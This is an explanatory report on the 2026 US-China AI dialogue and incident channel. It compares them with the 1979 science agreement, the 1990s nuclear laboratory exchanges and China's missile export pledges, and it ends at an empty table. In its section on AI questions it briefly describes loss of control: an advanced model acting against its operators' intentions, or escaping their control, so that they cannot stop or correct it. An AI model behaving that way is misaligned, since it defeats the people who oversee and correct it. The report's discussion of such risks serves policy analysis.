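# US-China talks on AI: summit agreements, earlier technology and arms-control precedents, and what made them last

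## How US-China summits produce commitments

The presidents of the United States and China have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at their meetings since 2023. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a standing AI dialogue and to set up an incident channel, which either government can use to warn the other about a serious AI incident. By then the two governments had been making promises to each other for nearly half a century, covering science, missile exports, nuclear weapons, encounters between their ships and aircraft and, in 2015, commercial cyber theft. Only some of those promises survived later disputes, so the older record gives a rough idea of how long the AI agreements may last.

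Readers need some knowledge of how summits work to interpret that record, because "the two leaders agreed" can describe anything from a remark over lunch to a signed, legally binding text.

### From ministers' talks to readouts

Ministers do most of the negotiating for a summit. They meet days or weeks earlier to work out which results, called deliverables, the leaders could announce. The leaders then approve the list and settle what the ministers left open. Before the presidents met in South Korea in October 2025, for instance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in Malaysia. According to a Geopolitechs transcript, Bessent told reporters that he looked forward to the two leaders confirming what the negotiators had discussed on farm purchases, and that extending the trade truce was ultimately Trump's decision. After a summit, each government publishes its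 own summary of the meeting, called a readout, which the other side need not accept.

The AI commitment of September 2026 came about in the same way. Bessent, He and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met in New York four days before Xi's visit to the White House, with an expiring trade truce at the top of their agenda (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). They also discussed a communication channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). By the end of that week, the White House had announced a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

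Sarah Beran, who oversaw President Biden's preparations for the 2023 meeting with Xi, described the usual run-up to a summit in the US-China Business Council's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Logistics start to dominate six weeks to two months before a visit. A state visit sends about 900 people across the Pacific, and the embassy negotiates every detail with the Chinese foreign ministry. Preparing policy requests competes for the same officials' time and needs a lot of it, because vague requests achieve nothing. Beran gave the example of a general Chinese promise to "do more" about drug precursor chemicals, which changes nothing inside the Chinese system. A useful request names specific police actions, and to draft one the White House must first get its own drug enforcement and justice officials to agree.

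The Beijing summit of May 2026 had little preparation of that kind. Former officials told Magnier (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit preparations falter as planning gaps unsettle Beijing*, that planning was inadequate with less than six weeks to go, and partly blamed Trump's dislike of process. Analysts told Wu (2026), in *US-China negotiations seek a quick Seoul search for deals*, that the ministers' last round of trade talks was a rushed precursor that would yield modest results. A US-China working group at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, NCAFP (2026), also thought the two sides had not prepared enough to fill in the details of a significant deal. Hurried negotiators can still announce a dialogue, a channel or a principle, because these require little detail at the time, but the gaps show later. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but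 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Beran treats any difference between the two governments' readouts as a sign of where friction will come. After the October 2025 meeting, the governments described their understanding on rare-earth export licences differently. A week later the White House changed its web page without announcing the change, and Beran suspects Chinese pressure was the reason. Governments can also use readouts to hint at demands. An analyst at CSIS's *Press Briefing* noted that the readout of a February 2026 phone call did not explicitly demand that Washington stop arming Taiwan, though Xi was plainly pushing in that direction. Some understandings appear in no readout. Beran thinks it is clear that the Trump administration privately agreed after the October meeting to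 hold off on new measures against China. Outsiders can infer such a deal only from leaks and from how the two governments behave.

### What each form of result obliges a government to do

The forms below run from the weakest to the strongest in legal and textual weight. The order does not predict which promises governments keep.

| Form | Who controls the text | What a government owes |
|---|---|---|
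| Parallel readouts | Each government writes its own | No legal duty; politically, at most the points that both texts record |
| Fact sheet | Usually one government, listing the results it wants known | No legal duty; its author can edit it alone |
| Joint statement | Both governments agree on one text | Normally no legal duty, but neither can disown the wording |
| Memorandum of understanding | Both, usually with signatures and set procedures | Usually a political duty to follow the procedures |
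| Binding agreement | Both, after whatever steps their own law requires | Performance under international law |

A document's title does little to settle whether it is legally binding. The State Department's legal memorandum *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* bases the answer on the parties' intent, as reflected in their language. The federal regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, likewise requires that the parties intend to be legally bound, not just politically. This test proved hard to apply in June 2026, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, collected legal opinions that ranged from "not binding" to "maybe". Duncan Hollis, once the State Department's chief treaty lawyer, called the text poorly drafted and its status "decidedly murky". The State Department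 later reported the memorandum to Congress as non-binding.

Careful drafters choose words that show whether a text is binding. In *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the US government said it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. US guidance is inconsistent about "will". A treaty manual quoted in the submission lists it among the softer words, while NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for staff of the US ocean and weather agency, lists it with "shall" as a sign of binding intent. The government also asked the Commission to stop calling non-binding texts "agreements". The Commission's drafters kept the word but limited their definition to written agreements, according to their chairman's report, *Non-Legally Binding International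 Agreements* (Fife, 2026).

A promise without legal force can still matter. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, cites the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made non-binding commitments on borders, human rights and confidence-building measures (steps such as advance notice that lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces). The guide also cites a 1969 complaint by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a statement so often that the country comes to feel bound by it. An AI pledge repeated from summit to summit could come to feel binding in the same way. Memoranda and joint statements may also record an intention to negotiate a binding agreement later, according to the Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer*.

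Putting a commitment in writing also affects who gets to see it. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and to publish most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that the law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and that Congress left unclear whether officials must write down a non-binding oral understanding. A memorandum on AI incidents negotiated by the Treasury should therefore be disclosed, but a military arrangement, or a pledge that two presidents made only aloud, might not be.

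### Why the results are seldom treaties

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after the Senate consents. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the steps. The president sends the text to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee doesn't have to act, and a treaty can remain there from one Congress to the next. If the committee sends it to the full Senate, senators may amend the text and then debate a resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations. Final approval takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 can block a treaty if all 100 vote.

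The Senate can also change the terms of a negotiated treaty by attaching a reservation, which alters US obligations. Mulligan explains that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions, and that the other country must accept a reservation as well. Chinese negotiators would thus have to deal with the Senate's terms after reaching agreement with the administration.

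Presidents have long avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require by making executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without one. From 1939 to 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count cited in The ALI Adviser. So the two-thirds rule cannot by itself explain why a US-China hotline or dialogue lacks legal force, since an executive agreement could often provide it. The US government says it likes non-binding texts because they are fast, involve few procedures and leave room to change course, and these advantages probably explain the choice.

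Limits on weapons are harder to agree to because a 1961 law, as amended, generally bars the executive branch from committing the United States to limit its forces in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. The Senate has also repeatedly declared that such limits should be submitted to it as treaties. Congress did approve the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American strategic missiles by ordinary legislation, but that agreement was a five-year stopgap. The 1961 law could apply to a binding cap on military AI, though not to a telephone line.

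China has no equivalent of the 34 senators who can block a treaty in the United States. The main decision comes early in the process, and outsiders rarely see it. Under rules in force since 2023, officials report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). The foreign ministry oversees the process, and ten types of treaty go to the national legislature's standing committee for ratification. Article 5 of the foreign relations law puts all foreign affairs under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" (translation by China Briefing, 2023).

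### Who speaks for each side

Summit preparation used to run through the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign policy. The national security adviser dealt with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and head of the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. According to Beran, a state visit is one of the few occasions when the Chinese foreign ministry can get results from other ministries. Speaking before the 2026 summits, Beran saw no such negotiating channel at work on the American side and advised companies to try the embassy instead.

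Economic officials filled much of that gap. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the eighth round of talks under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement has some advantages, since the trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, and both governments want the truce to last. But putting an AI agreement within trade talks invites linkage, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on another, and a dispute over tariffs could stall the agreement.

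The lead ministry also has to control what is being promised. Bessent and He can negotiate over tariffs and purchases because their governments' economic agencies carry out the result, but neither man commands troops. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the foreign or commerce ministry, so a promise about weapons works only if both militaries have orders to carry it out. Diplomats are better placed to maintain a broad agreement across many agencies, but only as long as those agencies listen to them.

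All of this is Track 1, meaning official talks. In Track 2 talks, experts without official authority meet; in Track 1.5 talks, officials join them in a private capacity. Participants in Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks can't commit their governments, but they can try out definitions and procedures that ministers might later adopt. This is especially useful when the official side has done little preparation.

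### Four AI questions under one heading

"AI" on a summit agenda covers at least four subjects, and a promise about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Talks on military AI concern which decisions armed forces hand to AI systems, above all decisions on nuclear weapons. The usual answer is human control, meaning that a person makes the specified decisions. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

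Misuse by non-state actors includes criminals using a model to attack a hospital's computers or terrorists using one to help build a biological weapon. The two governments' interests overlap most on this kind of misuse, and police, intelligence services and the companies that run the models are responsible for dealing with it.

Loss of control is the danger that an advanced model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The relevant people are those who develop or test frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). Both countries would gain from good tests, but a government that describes its tests or accidents in detail also reveals something about what its models can do.

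The two governments want opposite things on access to chips. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts told CNA that new curbs were already straining the truce within days of the November summit (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

Officials blur these lines, sometimes in a single sentence. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech of 10 November 2026 in which Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The testing falls under loss of control. The phrase about human judgment could refer to loss of control or to weapons, and a Chinese official could accept it in one sense while an American meant the other. The incident channel is similarly ambiguous, since a "serious incident" might be a crime committed with a model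 or a model that has escaped its operators' control, and different people would have to respond to each.

### What counts as a durable commitment

In this report, a commitment is durable if the two governments still observed, used or renewed it after the first serious political crisis that followed it. Governments observe a ban, use a hotline, and renew an agreement that has an expiry date. A hotline that nobody answers during a crisis fails this test, even if the equipment works. The AI agreements of autumn 2026 have not yet been through such a crisis, so it is too early to say whether they are durable.

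Durability is a modest standard, because a government can keep a pledge without changing its behavior. A state that already requires a human decision before any nuclear launch can promise human control and keep that promise for decades without doing anything differently. To show that a pledge changed conduct, one needs evidence that the government gave up something it would otherwise have done, for example by cancelling a missile sale or withdrawing an order to its hackers. One also has to rule out other causes, such as sanctions or a shift in the government's own plans. Evidence that a pledge changed conduct is therefore much harder to find than evidence of compliance. But a pledge that merely records existing practice still has some value, because a government that later wanted to drop the practice would have to break its word in public.

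## The 1979 science agreement and the nuclear laboratory exchanges

In January 1979, the month the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. The two countries renewed it in a much narrower form in December 2024. A smaller programme, in which American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together on guarding nuclear material, began in 1994 and collapsed in early 1999. Both are useful precedents for the exchange of AI testing methods that Bessent said he expected in November 2026, because in each case one government let its experts show a rival's experts how they work.

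### The science agreement

Scientists began planning cooperation before the diplomats finished negotiating. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, travelled to China in the summer of 1978 and proposed joint work in agriculture, seismology, public health, high-energy physics and other fields. Deng wanted American science for China's modernization, and both governments wanted a partner against the Soviet Union.

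The agreement Carter and Deng signed sets the general terms for the US government's research with China, and individual agencies sign their own arrangements under it. The Congressional Research Service estimates there are 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion. The departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services have the most.

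The agreement normally runs for five years at a time, so the two governments must regularly decide whether to renew it. In 2018 the first Trump administration renewed it with amendments on intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer. When the next deadline came, in August 2023, American officials wanted to renegotiate, and the two sides extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, to allow more time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*, it lapsed on 27 August 2024. Officials signed a protocol to amend and extend it in Beijing on 13 December. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, dates the new five-year term from the day of the lapse, so formally there was no gap, and the next deadline falls in August 2029.

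The protocol narrowed the agreement to basic research and explicitly excluded work to develop critical and emerging technologies, according to the State Department announcement reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). The US government's official list of those technologies includes AI, so an exchange on testing advanced models would probably need a separate arrangement. A US official also stressed to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement covers only cooperation between the two governments.

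The updated agreement also requires agencies to follow new rules to protect the safety and security of their researchers, a response to American worries about the risks of doing research in China. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists new and stronger provisions on transparency and on data reciprocity, under which each side should get data from the other on comparable terms. It says existing intellectual property protections continue. The South China Morning Post also mentions stronger provisions on settling disputes and closer review by US agencies of current and proposed projects.

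Republicans objected to the renewal even with these "robust national security guardrails", according to Martina and Brunnstrom (2024), in *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) agrees with them that China has probably gained more from the agreement over the years. But it argues that the United States now has more to learn, because China leads in several fields.

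The State Department published the revised text in April 2025. Hardly anyone noticed, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, because attention was on trade tensions and a State Department threat to revoke Chinese students' visas. The renewal shows that both governments wanted to keep the framework, but it is little evidence of how much joint research has followed, because an umbrella agreement doesn't oblige any agency to start a project. The agreement has outlasted the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the spying scandal of 1999 and the first Trump administration's trade war, so it is durable in the sense used here, though it now covers much less.

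### Guarding nuclear material together

The weapons laboratories were more wary of cooperating. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought back a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent an unauthorized detonation. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

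A formal programme came a decade later, after the Soviet collapse had made American officials worry about poorly guarded plutonium and uranium. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing in March 1994 and found its security practices lax or non-existent. The Clinton administration also wanted China to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up contacts, and in 1995 the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, accepted an American proposal.

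The main subject was the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Protection keeps intruders out with barriers, sensors and alarms. Control governs who may handle the material, and accounting measures how much there is, so that staff notice any loss. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the plan for a joint demonstration at the civilian institute, in a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments that measure it without opening or altering it. The Americans supplied the sensors, a computer to display entries and alarms, and the accounting software. Scientists from both countries dedicated the system on 21 July 1998, a few weeks after President Clinton's visit to Beijing, and published a primer on it in English and Chinese.

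American officials controlled the programme closely. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part, describes the controls in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). A group drawn from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the arms control agency approved every topic. Counterintelligence officers checked Chinese visitors and briefed American travellers, who brought their own interpreters to China. The Chinese visitors stayed out of areas where classified work took place, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories, and no American money went to China.

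Hecker found this bureaucracy "stifling". He had hoped to work on basic science and the safety of the weapons themselves, and he thinks Los Alamos lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists because the list of topics was so narrow. Congress's defence act for 1997 also ruled out the weapon safety work, by barring the Energy Department from spending money on cooperation with China on nuclear weapons technology, including weapon safety and the control of weapon use.

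Chinese scientists also set limits. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording seismic signals from mining in both countries to help test-ban analysts distinguish mine blasts from nuclear explosions. Prindle reports that the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing information that others could use to work out the yields of past tests. By late 1998 the programme's steering committee had nonetheless listed joint seismic work with that institute as a future activity, along with practice for on-site inspections and the use of one demonstrated technique at a Chinese fuel plant.

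### The Cox Report

None of that work took place. In June 1998 the House of Representatives had set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. The committee believed that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, so the reason for handing over the document was unclear.

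The committee charged in its public report of May 1999 that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and had design information "on a par with our own". Johnston and colleagues understood the committee to be alleging also that secrets had passed to China through the laboratory exchanges.

By then the exchanges had stopped. Some of the committee's conclusions became public in January, and in February the Chinese institutes began to postpone seismic work and visits. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, saying a Chinese official's presence there would only inflame passions. In October Congress suspended visits to the laboratories by citizens of China and other "sensitive" countries until security chiefs certified new safeguards, though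 the energy secretary could grant exceptions.

Critics attacked the Cox Report's evidence. Johnston and colleagues objected that readers could not tell what China had stolen from what it had found in open publications or worked out for itself. They also pointed out that only 35 of the report's roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons, and that those pages contained just 13 of its 1,886 references. John Spratt, a Democratic congressman, agreed that the record was thin, and in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* he attributed this to lack of time, since the committee had spent most of its term on satellites. China's government denied stealing anything and said its scientists had mastered the neutron bomb and smaller warheads by themselves.

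Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied to the Stanford critics that the report was "factually accurate" and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. That is hard to rebut without access to the information. Some of the critics had an interest too, since Di Capua was defending a programme he had worked on. The physicist Gordon Prather doubted the committee's findings on espionage but blamed the exchanges, among other Clinton policies, for security problems at the laboratories.

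The best available guide to what China gained is the intelligence agencies' damage assessment, which an independent panel reviewed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair, the agencies concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They did not know whether China had obtained blueprints, and they saw no apparent modernization of its deployed missiles. A presidential advisory board endorsed the assessment and rejected as extreme both the view that China had learned almost nothing and the view that it had nearly copied the W88.

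There was spying, but the public record doesn't tie it to the exchanges. Investigators suspected that the W88 information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, years before the programme started. Scientific contact did sometimes do harm, though. Peter Lee, an American physicist, admitted in 1997 that he had given Chinese weapons scientists classified information about laser research during a trip in 1985. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the 1999 scandal, never faced an espionage charge. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information and later accepted a guilty plea to one, and the judge apologized for the months he had spent in jail.

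### The failed restart and the Beijing centre

Both sides tried to revive the exchanges when relations improved. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose resuming them. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, asked for a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but never "beneficial". Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that the general would not give way because Chinese media had spread the American charges, and the country's bomb designers had found that even friends and relatives believed them.

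Cooperation moved to civilian institutions instead. American and Chinese agencies secured radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, improving protection at 11 facilities. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (Pregenzer, 2011) traces other work under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In 2011 the Obama administration and the Chinese government agreed to build a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in March 2016. Hecker believes that the methods also reached China's weapons sites through the civilian institute, but admits that Americans can't tell how much the weapons complex adopted. Chinese weapons scientists kept working with their Russian counterparts, mostly on weapons-related science and hardly at all on security.

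### Sharing ways to test AI

The nuclear programme's approved topics, such as measuring plutonium in a container or connecting a vault door to an alarm, do not help a scientist design a better warhead. Making the warhead itself safer, however, may require two teams to discuss how it is built.

Some methods for testing AI resemble the vault. Governments could probably compare how they isolate a model during a test, when they stop a trial and how they record an accident, without making either side's models more capable. Sharing the contents of a test can be riskier. To check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, testers compare its replies with correct answers, which may themselves be dangerous. A test of hacking ability may include working attacks. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance help testers, but also anyone else who wants to get more from the model. Scores,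 like China's seismic records, would show how advanced a programme is.

If the two governments kept the answers and scores to themselves, neither could judge whether the other's tests detect anything. The 1998 demonstration suggests a partial solution, in which the two sides work together on an example that neither minds showing. For AI, that could be an older model whose weights anyone can already download. A long interruption would do more damage to an AI exchange than to a nuclear one, because testers must revise their methods as models improve, whereas plutonium doesn't change from year to year.

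Another spying scandal is plausible. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report, charges that the Energy Department has let China exploit American research, and Hecker sees a resemblance to the Cox Report. Careful controls did not save the programme in 1999, but they gave its defenders a record to cite. Civilian bodies resumed work within a few years, which is a reason to assign AI testing talks to institutes with no military or intelligence role. The two sides could also record what each has gained from the exchange while relations are good, since a document like that would have helped Brooks in 2004.

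## Missile export pledges and nuclear arms talks, 1991 to 2026

Scientific cooperation gave each government something it wanted, but on missiles American officials were asking China to give up sales that earned its state companies money. Between 1991 and 2002 Chinese leaders promised several times to restrain missile exports, in increasingly specific terms and usually in return for relief from US sanctions. By 1998 American officials believed that China had stopped exporting complete missiles, but its companies were still exporting parts. Nuclear weapons have been harder to discuss. In 1998 the two presidents promised not to aim theirs at each other's countries, though neither side could check that the other had complied. Formal talks on nuclear arms have been rare and short.

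### Which missiles count

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that have limited their missile exports since 1987 under voluntary guidelines, not a treaty. The members share a policy on when to refuse an export, and they apply it to a common list of equipment and technology called the annex. They are strictest about Category I, which covers missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their major subsystems, and the plants that make them. Category II covers components and materials for such missiles. According to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, the range threshold was based on the 300-kilometre range of the Scud-B, a Soviet design and the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. The payload threshold was based on intelligence agencies' estimate that a country's first nuclear warhead would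 weigh at least 500 kilograms.

China did not help draw up these rules, and Wolfsthal doubted that its leaders shared the fear behind them. In the late 1980s they had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres. China had been within range of other countries' missiles for years and, unlike the United States, had no plans to send forces to the distant regions where missiles were spreading. Chinese planners worried more about advanced combat aircraft, which the guidelines exempt and which the United States exported in large numbers.

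The main dispute was over the M-11, a short-range missile that China had developed largely for export. It could reportedly carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, so Chinese officials concluded that it fell below the 300-kilometre limit. American officials replied that the guidelines covered it because it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load. Both sides had the physics right, but they disagreed about whether to judge the missile as sold or by what a buyer could make it do. An AI agreement that set limits by capability would run into the same difficulty, because users can make a model more capable by retraining it or giving it tools.

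### A pledge for a waiver, 1991 to 1993

In the spring of 1991, newspapers reported that US intelligence had sighted launch vehicles for Chinese M-11 missiles in Pakistan. That June, the George H. W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. One of them, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, launched satellites for foreign customers. The sanctions blocked US export licences for high-speed computers, missile technology and satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets.

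Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing in November, the most senior American official to visit publicly since the Tiananmen crackdown. At a news conference with no Chinese official beside him, he announced that the Chinese "intend to observe" the MTCR guidelines and parameters, and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" them. The Bush administration asked for clarification, and within four days the ministry had changed its wording to "intends to abide".

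Washington still wanted the promise in writing. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter on 1 February 1992. Four years later, neither government had made it public. On 22 February the foreign ministry declared that China would act in accordance with the guidelines once the United States had "effectively" lifted its sanctions. The sanctions ended on 23 March. No public Chinese statement during this period named the M-11.

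In remarks printed in the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. and China* (1994), Qian dated China's commitment to March 1992, after the sanctions had ended. If so, no earlier delivery by Chinese companies could have broken it, including the delivery of M-11 guidance units to Pakistan described in press reports from January 1992.

In December 1992 newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some American officials argued that China might not have violated the guidelines if its engineers had modified the missiles. The Clinton administration inherited the debate and concluded in August 1993 that China had shipped M-11 equipment, but it did not conclude that China had shipped complete missiles. Equipment belongs to Category II, so the penalty was fairly narrow. For two years, 11 Chinese aerospace bodies could not get US government contracts or licences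 for items on the annex. A finding that China had shipped complete missiles would have required much broader sanctions.

Wolfsthal suspected that China had shipped the equipment in retaliation for the American decision in September 1992 to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Chinese officials said the sale broke a 1982 communiqué in which Washington had said it intended to reduce arms sales to the island gradually. They refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless the Americans reversed the sale. But retaliation seems unlikely to have been the main cause, because Pakistan's contract for the M-11 reportedly dated from 1988 and the reports about guidance units appeared before the F-16 decision. Anger over Taiwan may still have made Chinese leaders less willing to stop a sale already under way.

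### The joint statement of 1994

The 1993 sanctions also hurt American companies. Satellites were not on the annex, but some of their components were, and Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for an exemption. Within a week of announcing the sanctions, the administration said it was ready to discuss lifting them. On the eve of Clinton's meeting with President Jiang Zemin in Seattle that November, it formally proposed a waiver in exchange for a more detailed Chinese promise. Jiang agreed only to "discussions" and complained about the F-16s. The administration also weakened the sanctions by moving the licensing of three satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Wolfsthal noticed no effect on Chinese behaviour.

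Real negotiations began in September 1994 and took about a month. On 4 October Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed a joint statement under which the United States would first take the measures necessary to lift the sanctions. Once it had, China would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

The phrase "inherently capable" was meant to settle the argument over the M-11. The U.S. State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that the ban covers any missile that can generate enough energy to carry that payload that far, whatever range and payload its maker advertises. The American reading of the M-11 was correct under this test. The promise was also stricter than the MTCR's guidelines, which set a strong presumption of refusal but let members approve an export.

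Christopher called the result a "global and verifiable ban", but the joint statement contains no verification procedure. Qian again avoided naming the M-11, and Wolfsthal noted that Chinese officials never admitted that the guidelines covered it. Scherr (1994), in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, a report for the US government's information agency, described a ban on missiles "and their components", but the ban in the joint statement covers only missiles. Components came under a looser sentence in which the two sides reaffirmed their "respective commitments" to the guidelines and parameters, which left each government to decide what its commitments were.

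American negotiators had wanted a binding agreement that also covered the annex, but they accepted less, and for years officials gave conflicting accounts of what they had obtained. According to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a 1996 State Department fact sheet described China as committed to controls consistent with both the guidelines and the annex. A Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress that China had not made that commitment on the annex. In 1998, the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told reporters in Beijing that the Chinese promise was a general commitment that was not internationally binding and did not necessarily cover everything on the annex (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). A Chinese company selling missile parts could therefore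 have cited the American government's own description of the pledge in its defence.

The waiver let China buy American satellites worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as the Los Angeles Times' *China and Arms* noted at the time. A senior official told the newspaper that the waiver was "not an economic decision". *China and Arms* accepted this but questioned whether, given its 1991 pledge, China would keep its side of the deal.

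### From a promise to a regulation

Clinton and Jiang repeated the commitment at their Washington meeting in October 1997. Their statement, which the Acronym Institute reproduced, again used the words "respective commitments". In March 1998 the United States offered additional satellite launches if China joined the MTCR and ended all missile cooperation with Iran. China declined, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. At the Beijing summit in June, it agreed only to "actively study joining".

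India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before that summit, and the tests prompted a broader promise. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on South Asia*, the presidents reaffirmed policies against exporting equipment, materials or technology that could "in any way assist" India's or Pakistan's nuclear-capable missiles. That wording plainly includes missile parts, but it applies only to exports to those two countries.

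The trade in parts continued regardless. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) cites a CIA report that Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in the first half of 1999. In February 2000 the Clinton administration stopped reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. Two of its officials, Gary Samore and Robert Einhorn, then spent months negotiating a new arrangement, which Clinton and Jiang approved at a regional summit in Brunei.

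The arrangement consisted of two announcements on 21 November 2000, less than an hour apart. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints both. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had no intention of helping any country, "in any way", to develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, defined as those that could carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China would also publish a list of missile-related goods, including those with civilian uses, and require exporters to get a licence for each sale. The State Department then waived the sanctions that US law required for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and resumed processing satellite licences. It imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers, but these had little economic effect because both countries were already under American restrictions.

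The Chinese announcement copied the MTCR's thresholds without mentioning the MTCR. An embassy spokesman told Scoblic that China saw no "rush" to join rules made without it. A unilateral statement let Beijing present the limits as its own policy, which was probably easier to defend at home than a concession. An American official guessed that China was also returning a favor, since the administration had gotten Congress to grant it permanent normal trade relations that autumn. Scoblic adds that Beijing may have wanted to head off a Senate bill that would have made sanctions mandatory.

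| Exchange | What the United States gave | What China gave | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
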